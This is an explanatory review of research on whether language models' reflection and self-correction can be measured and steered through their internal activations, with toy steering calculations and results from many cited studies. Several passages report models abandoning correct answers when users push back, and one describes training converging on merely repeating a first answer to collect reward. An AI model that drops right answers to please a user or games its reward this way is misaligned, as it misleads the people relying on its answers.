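# Can Language Models' Self-Correction and Reflection Be Turned Up or Down from the Inside?

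## What do reflection, self-correction and internal intervention mean?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one small piece at a time. While working through a problem, a model sometimes stops, goes back over what it has written and changes it. This can catch mistakes, but it also makes answers longer and more expensive to produce. Since about 2025, several research groups have tried to control this behavior from the inside by altering the numbers a model computes as it writes, without giving it new instructions or retraining it.

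A language model is asked how many pencils Maria has left after she buys 7 packs of 12 and gives away 15. It writes that 7 × 12 = 74, so she has 74 − 15 = 59 pencils left. Then it writes "Wait, let me check that." It might multiply again, get 84 and correctly answer 69, or it might repeat that 7 × 12 is 74 and answer 59 again.

Both versions contain reflection, text in which a model re-examines reasoning it has already written, whether or not it changes anything. Both also contain backtracking, the act of going back to recheck or abandon a line of reasoning instead of continuing or committing to an answer. Only the first version contains self-correction, the replacement of a wrong step or answer with a right one. The sentence that gives 59 is an answer proposal, a statement of a candidate answer at which the model could plausibly have stopped.

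Reflection often leaves a model's answer unchanged. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, ran three models on mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping. *First Try Matters* (2025) calls reflections "confirmatory" when they leave the answer as it was, right or wrong. In its measurements, the text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

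Researchers define backtracking and related behaviours differently. For Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, backtracking means that the model abandons its current approach and explores another. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) are just as strict. They count checking a result as verification, and count a step as backtracking only if it reverses course. Under that rule, the second pencil version contains no backtracking. Cheng and colleagues instead look at whether a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" comes straight after a proposed answer, and both versions would meet that criterion. Backtracking rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

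### Who asks for the reflection, and whose mistake is it?

Nobody told the pencil model to check its work, but in most earlier research the models were told to. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used three steps: the model answers, a second prompt tells it to review the answer, and a third tells it to answer again using its review. The paper introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for correction without outside help. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) lists kinds of outside help, including programs that run the model's code, search engines, human feedback and the known right answer. If someone tells the model that 59 is wrong, and it then finds 69, the correction is not intrinsic.

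The mistake can also come from someone else. An experimenter can write flawed reasoning, give it to the model as partly finished work, and see whether the model notices the error. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) calls this situational reflection and keeps "self-reflection" for a model's own output. The difference matters because a model that has just computed 7 × 12 as 74 may well do so again, whereas a planted error may be one it would never make. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (Chang, Lee and Wu, 2025) uses "intrinsic reflection" for how a model handles planted errors when no cue such as "Wait" prompts it to look again, not for reflection on the model's own errors.

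### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

How often a model reflects without prompting depends heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests and good responses to them. They usually make a reasoning model by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes long attempts at these problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. The written-out working is called the chain of thought.

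Another way to produce a reasoning model, which takes less computing power, is distillation: training a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), built on the existing Qwen and Llama models. A large share of the steering experiments use these distilled models.

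Venhoff and colleagues compared five distilled models with five ordinary counterparts on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences per response, against 14.4, and spent a larger share of them on backtracking and expressing uncertainty. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found a far wider gap. A small Qwen model reflected in about 0.6% of its responses to a set of mathematics problems, while the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it on R1's outputs reflected in almost all of them. Both papers use their labels loosely, though. Zhu and colleagues put an instruction-tuned Llama model in their "pretrained" group, and most of the models that Venhoff and colleagues call "base models" were also instruction-tuned.

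### What there is inside to change

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. The vector for a token at a given layer is its activation, or hidden state. A layer never swaps the old vector for a new one. It reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result:

h(next layer) = h + F(h)

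Here h is the layer's input activation and F(h) is the layer's contribution, which also draws on the activations of earlier tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The same is true of anything a researcher adds, which is why the interventions below can work.

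Real activations are long lists of numbers. Each activation in Gaperon, the 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Each activation can depend only on its own token and the ones before it, so only the latest token's activation can depend on the whole text so far. In the pencil problem, the model therefore computes the probability that "Wait" follows "59 pencils left." from the activation at that full stop.

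### Steering, worked through with small numbers

Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to activations while the model runs. To find the vector, most researchers use the difference in means. They collect activations from cases where the model shows the behaviour and from cases where it doesn't, average each group, and subtract:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a₊ − (1/n₋) Σ a₋

The a₊ are the n₊ activations with the behaviour and the a₋ are the n₋ activations without it. The result v is the steering vector. During generation the researcher replaces an activation h with

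h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes away from it. The model's weights, its trained parameters, stay as they were, as *CircuitSteer* (2026) notes.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers. At two full stops where the model then wrote "Wait", the activations were (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), which average to (4, 1, 1). At two full stops where it continued without writing "Wait", they were (1, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0), which average to (1, 2, 1). So v = (4, 1, 1) − (1, 2, 1) = (3, −1, 0). The third number of v is 0 because both groups have the same average there.

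Now the model reaches a new full stop with h = (2, 2, 5). To see how steering affects the next word, suppose this is the last layer and only "Wait" or "So" can follow. The score for "Wait" is the first number in h minus the second, and the score for "So" is always 2. The standard conversion from scores to probabilities gives the following.

| α | Steered activation | Score for "Wait" | Probability of "Wait" |
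|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3, 5) | −4 | 0.2% |
| 0 | (2, 2, 5) | 0 | 12% |
| +0.5 | (3.5, 1.5, 5) | 2 | 50% |
| +1 | (5, 1, 5) | 4 | 88% |

Real steering usually happens in a middle layer, and the later layers can amplify the change, cancel it out or turn it into something else. Researchers therefore have to run the model to find the effect, whereas in this example we can calculate it by hand.

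The recipe's vector, v, also captures unwanted differences between the two groups. If the "Wait" cases came mostly from hard problems, v would represent difficulty as well as reflection. Zhu and colleagues guarded against one such mix-up by comparing tokens of the same kind, for instance full stops just before "wait" with full stops that led to no reflection in the next 100 tokens. Venhoff and colleagues subtracted the average over their whole dataset, which is easier but controls for less.

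The effect of a given α also depends on how the vector is scaled and which update formula is used. Venhoff and colleagues rescale each vector to the average length of an activation. Zhu and colleagues use a different update, h′ = h + α⟨h, v⟩v, in which ⟨h, v⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results. In the toy case that sum is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) + 5 × 0 = 4, so α = 1 would add four copies of v instead of one. For an activation such as (0, 2, 5), the sum is −2, so a positive α would push away from reflection. This update amplifies whatever amount of the direction is already there. Zhu and colleagues got their best accuracy on one model at α = 0.03, but we can't infer from that what 0.03 would do under the plain formula.

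Researchers also choose which tokens to intervene at. Chang and colleagues add their vector once, at one token and one layer, while McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, add theirs at every token the model generates. Cheng and colleagues do both. They intervene at a single answer proposal to test whether the probability of "Wait" changes immediately, and intervene continuously to see what happens to the rest of the chain of thought. Continuous intervention can degrade the text, because every altered activation feeds into the computation of later ones and the disturbance can build up. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) point this out in *ReflCtrl*, and they steer only at the start of each reasoning step.

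### Other ways of looking inside

Ablation means removing something to see whether the behaviour depends on it. In the toy example, removing the direction v from h = (2, 2, 5) means subtracting 0.4v, which leaves (0.8, 2.4, 5), an activation with no component along v. Steering with a negative α is different because it can push that component past zero and make it negative.

A researcher can also ablate latents, the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that represents each activation as a combination of a few latents from a very large set, then rebuilds the activation from them. A crosscoder does the same for several layers or several models at once. Each latent has its own direction in the residual stream, so a researcher can steer with it or ablate it by setting it to zero. McKenzie and colleagues did both. They boosted latents unrelated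 to the question, which pushed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model off topic, and found that the model sometimes broke off with a phrase like "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. It made more than one attempt in 7.4% of responses, but only 5.5% when they ablated 26 latents that they had linked to staying on or drifting off topic. This suggests that those latents contribute to the restarts, but most restarts happen without them.

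The logit lens reads activations without changing them. As *MicroLens* (2026) defines it, the lens applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows the words that activation already favours. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, applied it to a steering vector to check whether the vector did more than make the word "wait" likelier. The lens can mislead, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. A probe also reads activations. It is a simple classifier that uses them to predict something, such as whether the answer will be correct. Both tools can show that an activation contains information, but showing that the model uses that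 information requires changing the activation and observing the output.

### Three outcomes to keep apart

After an intervention, researchers can measure how much the model reflects, how long its responses are, and how many of its answers are right. Any of these can change without the others changing. The numbers below are an invented example of a model answering 100 problems under four conditions.

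| Condition | Reflections per answer | Tokens per answer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Steering towards reflection | 8 | 2,200 | 70 |
| Steering away from reflection | 1 | 600 | 69 |
| Prompt to show every step | 3 | 1,800 | 74 |

Steering towards reflection made the model reflect far more but didn't change its accuracy. The prompt made answers longer and better without adding reflection. The total in the second row stayed at 70, but the model might still have corrected five wrong answers and spoiled five right ones. Counting self-corrections therefore requires checking which individual answers went from wrong to right.

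Yan and colleagues got a result close to the second row when they steered a distilled Llama model towards reflection on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. Average length rose 124%, from about 1,596 tokens to 3,577, and accuracy went from 90.09% to 90.25%.

Many studies measure only some of the three and let one stand in for another. In their main results, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy and length but don't count reflections, and they treat longer responses as a sign of deeper reflection. Chang and colleagues infer the level of reflection from accuracy on problems with planted errors. Researchers who do count reflections often count words. Ward and colleagues, for example, use the share of a model's words that are "wait" or "hmm", a measure they first checked against human and automated judges. This measure is quick and repeatable, but an intervention could in principle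 raise it by making the model say "wait" more often without rechecking anything. McKenzie and colleagues' approach is better for this purpose because they report how often the model starts again separately from how often the new attempt beats the old one.

### Why the evidence comes from open-weight models

Steering and ablation involve reading and changing a model's activations while it runs, which requires access to its weights. Customers of a closed commercial model exchange only text with it, so they can prompt it to check its work and count how often it does, but they cannot add a vector to its residual stream. The developer can run such experiments, but the public learns the results only if the developer publishes them.

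The public evidence comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. Yan and colleagues say they chose the DeepSeek distilled models because they are publicly available. Cheng and colleagues used three models with 32 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Olmo and DeepSeek families. Chang and colleagues used a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 4 billion, and neither is a reasoning model. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, and a finding about how easily reflection can be turned up or down in a model with 3 billion parameters may not hold for one many times its size.

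## Do models fix their mistakes when asked to check their work?

Asking a model to check its answer takes only a prompt, so researchers have tried it on closed commercial models as well as open ones. In 2023, models' second answers were usually no better than their first, and often worse. Models from 2025 and 2026 do better on some tasks, mainly those where a wrong answer is easy to spot. But they still change right answers to wrong ones, and on some tests they do this more often than they fix mistakes.

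### The first tests, in 2023

Huang and colleagues investigated why earlier papers had reported large gains. Two of the earlier methods, RCI and Reflexion, compared each answer with the known correct answer and stopped revising once they matched. Because only wrong answers were revised, revision could not lower the score, and even random guessing would raise it. Huang and colleagues had models answer, review and answer again, both with and without this rule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

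| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised twice without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably has to do with the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant. A request to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. The researchers also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all three.

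Huang and colleagues found that papers had also overstated the benefit by using a weak first prompt and by not accounting for extra computation. On a writing task with constraints, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the review prompt explained the task better than the first prompt had. When the first prompt included the full instructions, the model scored 81.8 without revision, and revision lowered that to 75.1. In a test of debate, three copies of GPT-3.5 got 83.0% of grade-school problems right after producing nine responses, while a simple majority vote among nine independent responses got 88.2%.

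A model that fails to correct itself might be unable to find the mistake or unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and labelled the first wrong step in each faulty one. People without special expertise did the labelling for four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

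To test whether PaLM 2 could fix its mistakes, researchers told it where the first one was. The model replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it restarted from a random step. PaLM 2 could often fix a mistake once somebody else had found it, although being given the location also let it know that there was a mistake to fix.

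In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) used the FlipFlop experiment to test how models respond when a user questions their answers. They gave ten models seven classification tasks and replied to each answer with one of five challenges. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The drop was 6.4 points for GPT-4 and 35.1 for Claude 1.3. It also varied with the wording of the challenge. Accuracy fell 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?" The second challenge hints that the answer is wrong, so the experiment measures deference to the user as well as checking.

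All ten models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy went down.

### How can revision lower accuracy if it targets wrong answers?

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. It then revises all its answers, spoiling 10% of the right ones and correcting 30% of the wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 6, so it ends with 78. The score falls even though the correction rate is three times the spoiling rate, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones. The same rates would change the score by a different amount if the model had started with a different score.

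| Right at first | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| 80 | 8 | 6 | 78 |
| 90 | 9 | 3 | 84 |

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes this as a formula. If A is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then

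change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Setting the change to zero gives A = R / (R + H), the starting accuracy at which revision breaks even. In the example, that is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Above that level, always revising lowers the model's accuracy. This can happen even when the model is given the location of its error. Tyen and colleagues calculated from their results on shuffled objects that revision would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8%.

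Zhang measured how often 29 open-weight models corrected their wrong answers and how often they spoiled their right ones. Two of the results show that the net effect on accuracy also depends on how many first answers were right. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, each corrected 35.0% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because only 230 of its 1,319 first answers were right. The larger model spoiled only 5.4%, but 2,921 of its 3,270 first answers were right, so it spoiled 159 answers while correcting 122, and its accuracy fell 1.1 points.

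Always revising lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from statements about correlations. Among these models, the five that DeepSeek distilled from R1 all improved on GSM8K, by 1.6 to 6.5 points, but all got slightly worse on BoolQ. The four of them with Corr2Cause results all improved on that task. Reasoning models can therefore gain from an explicit second look, depending on the task.

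The largest GSM8K gains should be read with caution because many of the first-attempt scores are oddly low. Llama-3.1-70B got 35.5%, whereas an older Llama 2 model of the same size got 62.0% in tests by Huang and colleagues. Zhang's settings varied from model to model, and at least one run allowed only 256 tokens per answer. In some cases, the second attempt may only have completed a cut-off answer or fixed its format, rather than corrected a mistake.

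Zhang also tested five wordings of the follow-up request on 11 models, keeping their first answers to BoolQ questions fixed. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger encouragement to switch made the models change additional answers, more of them from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

If always revising is a bad policy, a model could revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained small classifiers to choose which answers to revise, using signs available after the first answer, such as the model's confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but selective revision raised it to 86.0%. With Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision eliminated the whole gain. Zhang calls the classifier results exploratory because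 the records do not show that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

### Which tasks benefit?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, expected that whether models fix their mistakes would depend on how easily they can check their work. Their clearest case is SAT, a puzzle that lists conditions such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and asks for values that satisfy all of them. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set only requires going through the list. They also used difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and three word games.

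The models received no outside feedback. The table shows the percentage right before and after revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
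| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

"Gemini Pro" refers to two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it for HLE and two of the games. Including the games, scores rose in 31 of 35 comparisons, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant.

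On SAT puzzles, the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Mistral Large did so most often, on 2.1% of the puzzles, but it also corrected its answers on 32.5%. On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all its answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point despite the many revisions.

Checking their work helped models less, and less consistently, in the games. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues interpret this as over-revision. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite replaced 85.0% of its clues and did better, so frequent changes alone can't explain the drop.

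Two other language models rated each of the 23 kinds of task in BBEH on how much reasoning it needs and how easily an answer can be verified. Gains tended to be larger on tasks with higher ratings (rank correlations of 0.54 for reasoning and 0.65 for ease of verification). Scores on logic-grid puzzles rose by 16.2 points on average, while scores on film recommendations, which were rated low on both measures, fell by 4.3 points.

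These gains may be overstated for two reasons. First, on short-answer BBEH, the initial prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and give the exact answer, while the revision prompt asked for reasoning and then an answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come just from reasoning about the question, a problem similar to the weak first prompts that Huang and colleagues described. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompts added no information about the task, but that doesn't rule this out. Second, they didn't compare revision with a vote among several fresh answers. The very low rate of spoiled answers on SAT is harder to explain by these problems.

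### Other recent tests

Gemini Pro gained least in most of these comparisons, partly because it had fewer wrong answers to correct. Its errors may also have been harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model. GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors over three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. A model may fix an arithmetic mistake by redoing the calculation, but it needs a new approach if it set the problem up wrongly.

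Models also have more trouble correcting errors when the errors are their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models failed to correct an average of 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from an outside source. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%.

Checking seems to fix very few mistakes on short factual questions. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong after being asked once to answer again. Asking again, up to the fifth turn, fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, but that is copying from the user rather than self-correction. A model can redo a sum, but if it has stored the wrong fact, it has nothing to check it against. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy didn't rise steadily with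 more rounds of checking, and that wrong multiple-choice answers in particular tended to stay.

Some recent models still change their answers often when users push back. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four leading models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. Some models gave up right answers while others kept them, and their accuracy on the first answers did not fully explain the difference. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with an argument for a wrong option, and they abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. That test challenged only right answers, so it doesn't measure how often models correct wrong ones when challenged.

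### When the request names the target

Researchers also use "self-correction" to mean getting a model to make its answers less biased or toxic. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, credit Ganguli and colleagues (2023) with introducing this version. Researchers usually tell the model not to rely on stereotypes. With only such an instruction, Mistral-7B's share of unbiased answers rose from 58.6% to 87.0% on questions about age and from 69.4% to 88.1% on questions about disability.

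The instruction here tells the model what kind of answer to give, while "check your work" leaves it to find out what is wrong. The context in these questions never contains enough information, so the right answer is always that nobody can tell. A model can give that answer by becoming more cautious, without finding any mistake. Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether models recognise their better response, by asking them to choose the less toxic of two of their own. Mistral-7B chose correctly less often than its revisions had reduced toxicity, which suggests it could improve a response without recognising which version was better.

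### What did training for self-correction change?

The 2023 models had learned to answer questions, but nobody had trained them specifically to revise their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Google's Gemini models to do this. Before this training, asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to revise its answers to competition mathematics problems lowered its accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%.

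Training a model on its own successful corrections didn't solve the problem. The model still changed 19.6% of all answers from right to wrong. When the researchers added examples of right answers staying right, one version no longer turned any right answers wrong or wrong answers right. The models also learned to correct the mistakes in the training examples better than the new mistakes they made themselves.

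Plain reinforcement learning failed for a different reason. A model can earn full reward by correcting its first answer, or by making the first answer as good as possible and then repeating it. Training settled on the second strategy. The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. In the first, it rewards a right second answer while a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model, so the two attempts can't simply merge. In the second, it trains both attempts and adds a bonus to the second answer's reward:

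bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. On the second attempt, correcting a wrong answer scores 1 + α, keeping a right answer scores 1, and changing a right answer to a wrong one receives a penalty of α.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
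| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

On math problems, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong ones, so SCoRe mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. On programming problems, Gemini 1.0 Pro became much better at fixing its mistakes. The share of all problems where it corrected a wrong answer rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the share where it spoiled a right one fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

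Later work has concentrated on finding the mistake. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B alternate between writing a solution and criticising it. Without special training, this soon stalled because the critic gave rising scores to solutions that weren't getting better. The same model could often locate an error when it also saw a correct solution, so they trained it to give the same criticism without seeing the correct solution. On hard science questions, accuracy was 1.5% with no checking, 2.1% with the untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one.

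*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a loop of this kind, built from publicly available models, reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Its prompts, which appear in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), instruct the checking model to report every error and not to fix any. Tyen and colleagues also separated finding errors from fixing them, but here a model finds them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses training that rewards the model for finding and resolving problems in its own proofs before it finishes.

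Training a model to check answers can also improve its first answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model only to judge its own answers and found that it also got better at solving problems. When Wu and Raghunathan trained the solution writer with a critic in the loop, its first-attempt accuracy on their "hard" set rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. *First Try Matters* found the same pattern when it varied the training data. Models trained on reasoning that continued to the sixth candidate answer scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on reasoning that stopped at the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. A higher final score after such training is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to correct itself.

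## What happens inside a model just before it reconsiders?

Before a reasoning model writes "Wait", its middle layers already favour words such as "but" and "so". Researchers can make "Wait" more or less likely by changing activations in earlier layers. It is harder to show that these activations make a model re-examine its answer, partly because a model can switch answers without writing anything.

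### How a request to revise changes activations

A request such as "make this less toxic" can change the activations of every token that comes after it. *Intrinsic Self-Correction in LLMs* (2025) tests whether the request pushes those activations along a single direction, as a steering vector does. In its detoxification experiment, a model completes a sentence and is then prompted, over several rounds, to evaluate how toxic its completion is and rewrite it. The experiment also uses prompts for more toxic rewrites, which should push the activations the opposite way.

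If every round pushes in the same direction, toxic words should become steadily less likely. Suppose the next word must be either toxic or harmless. Let r be the probability of a toxic word divided by that of a harmless one before any request, and let S be the total amount by which the requests have lowered the scores of toxic words relative to harmless ones. Then

probability of a toxic word = r × e^(−S) / (1 + r × e^(−S))

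If the odds start even (r = 1) and the push is 1 per round, the probability falls from 50% to 27%, then 12%, then 5% over three rounds.

In later rounds, toxicity alone didn't explain the real shifts, perhaps because little toxicity was left to remove. In one example, a man runs outside with a baseball bat, and the rewrites mostly change his reason, from confronting an intruder to defending his mother and then to keeping her safe.

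Across six models and four tasks related to morality, such prompts shifted activations in directions that aligned with steering vectors, even when the vectors came from a separate collection of texts. Adding a prompt's shift directly to the activations could change behaviour more effectively than the prompt itself, which suggests that the prompt works largely through this shift. But these prompts name the quality to remove, so the result may not apply to finding mistakes in arithmetic.

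### From "detailed" to "Wait", layer by layer

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, used the logit lens to trace what happens across a model's layers before it writes "Wait". They studied two small reasoning models and divided each model's layers, numbered from 0, into three stages.

| Stage | Words that stand out | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (36 layers) |
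|---|---|---|---|
| Latent control | "detailed" or "concise" | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 |
| Semantic pivot | "but" and "so" | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 |
| Overt behaviour | "Wait" | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 |

To find the latent-control stage, the researchers took 200 problems from GSM8K and wrote two prompts for each, one calling for detailed reasoning and the other for concise reasoning. At each layer, they subtracted one prompt's last-token activations from the other's and applied the logit lens to the difference. In the middle layers, the difference decoded to words like "detailed" and "extensive" in one direction and "concise" and "shorter" in the other. Some of the words were Chinese, although the problems were in English.

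For the later stages, the researchers let the models answer normally and examined the activation just before every "Wait". This gave 535 samples from the DeepSeek model and 1,553 from the Qwen model. In the DeepSeek model, words such as "but", "however", "so" and "therefore" became prominent around layer 18, and "Wait" entered the 20 most likely words at layer 21. In the Qwen model, the same two changes happened at layers 23 and 26.

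In all of these samples, the model went on to write "Wait". Du and colleagues didn't trace comparable moments where it continued without writing the word, so the stages describe how "Wait" emerges but not what distinguishes those moments from others. "But" and "so" might also become prominent before many ordinary sentences.

To measure the competition between the two groups of words, they calculated a ratio for each layer:

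deep-thinking trend = average probability of turning-point words / average probability of summarising words

If turning-point words such as "but" average 3% and summarising words such as "so" average 1%, the ratio is 3. A higher ratio is supposed to mean that the model is more likely to keep reasoning, and a lower one that it is about to finish.

The measure has a flaw, because the turning-point list also includes "Wait". All of the Qwen model's reflection words are also on its turning-point list, as are all of the DeepSeek model's except "Hmm". Anything that makes "Wait" more likely therefore raises the ratio, even if "but" doesn't become more likely relative to "so". Du and colleagues plotted the overlapping words separately and found that they account for much of the turning-point group's probability in the last layers. The overlap should matter less in the pivot layers, where they use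 the ratio.

### Does the early stage control the later ones?

Du and colleagues then tested whether changing the early stage would change the later ones. They first added "Be detailed" or "Be concise" to the prompt. In the latent-control layers, "Be detailed" moved the activations along the "detailed" direction and "Be concise" moved them against it, while earlier layers showed no consistent trend. "Be detailed" also raised the ratio in the pivot layers and the probability of reflection words in the last layers, while "Be concise" lowered both.

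A prompt can affect every layer in many ways, so the researchers also steered the latent-control layers directly. Adding the "detailed" direction raised the ratio and made reflection words more likely, while subtracting it had the opposite effect, and stronger steering had larger effects. The DeepSeek model showed the same pattern at 371 points where it wrote "Hmm" instead of "Wait", and at 731 points where it wrote "Wait" while answering medical questions.

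These experiments show that changing the early layers changes the probability of "Wait", but not that the effect passes through the competition between "but" and "so". A vector added at layer 10 can still be in the residual stream at the last layers, so it could raise the probability of "Wait" directly while also raising that of "but" as a side effect. To test this, researchers could steer the early layers while holding the pivot layers' preference between "but" and "so" at its normal level. If "Wait" still became more likely, the pivot stage would not be necessary for the effect.

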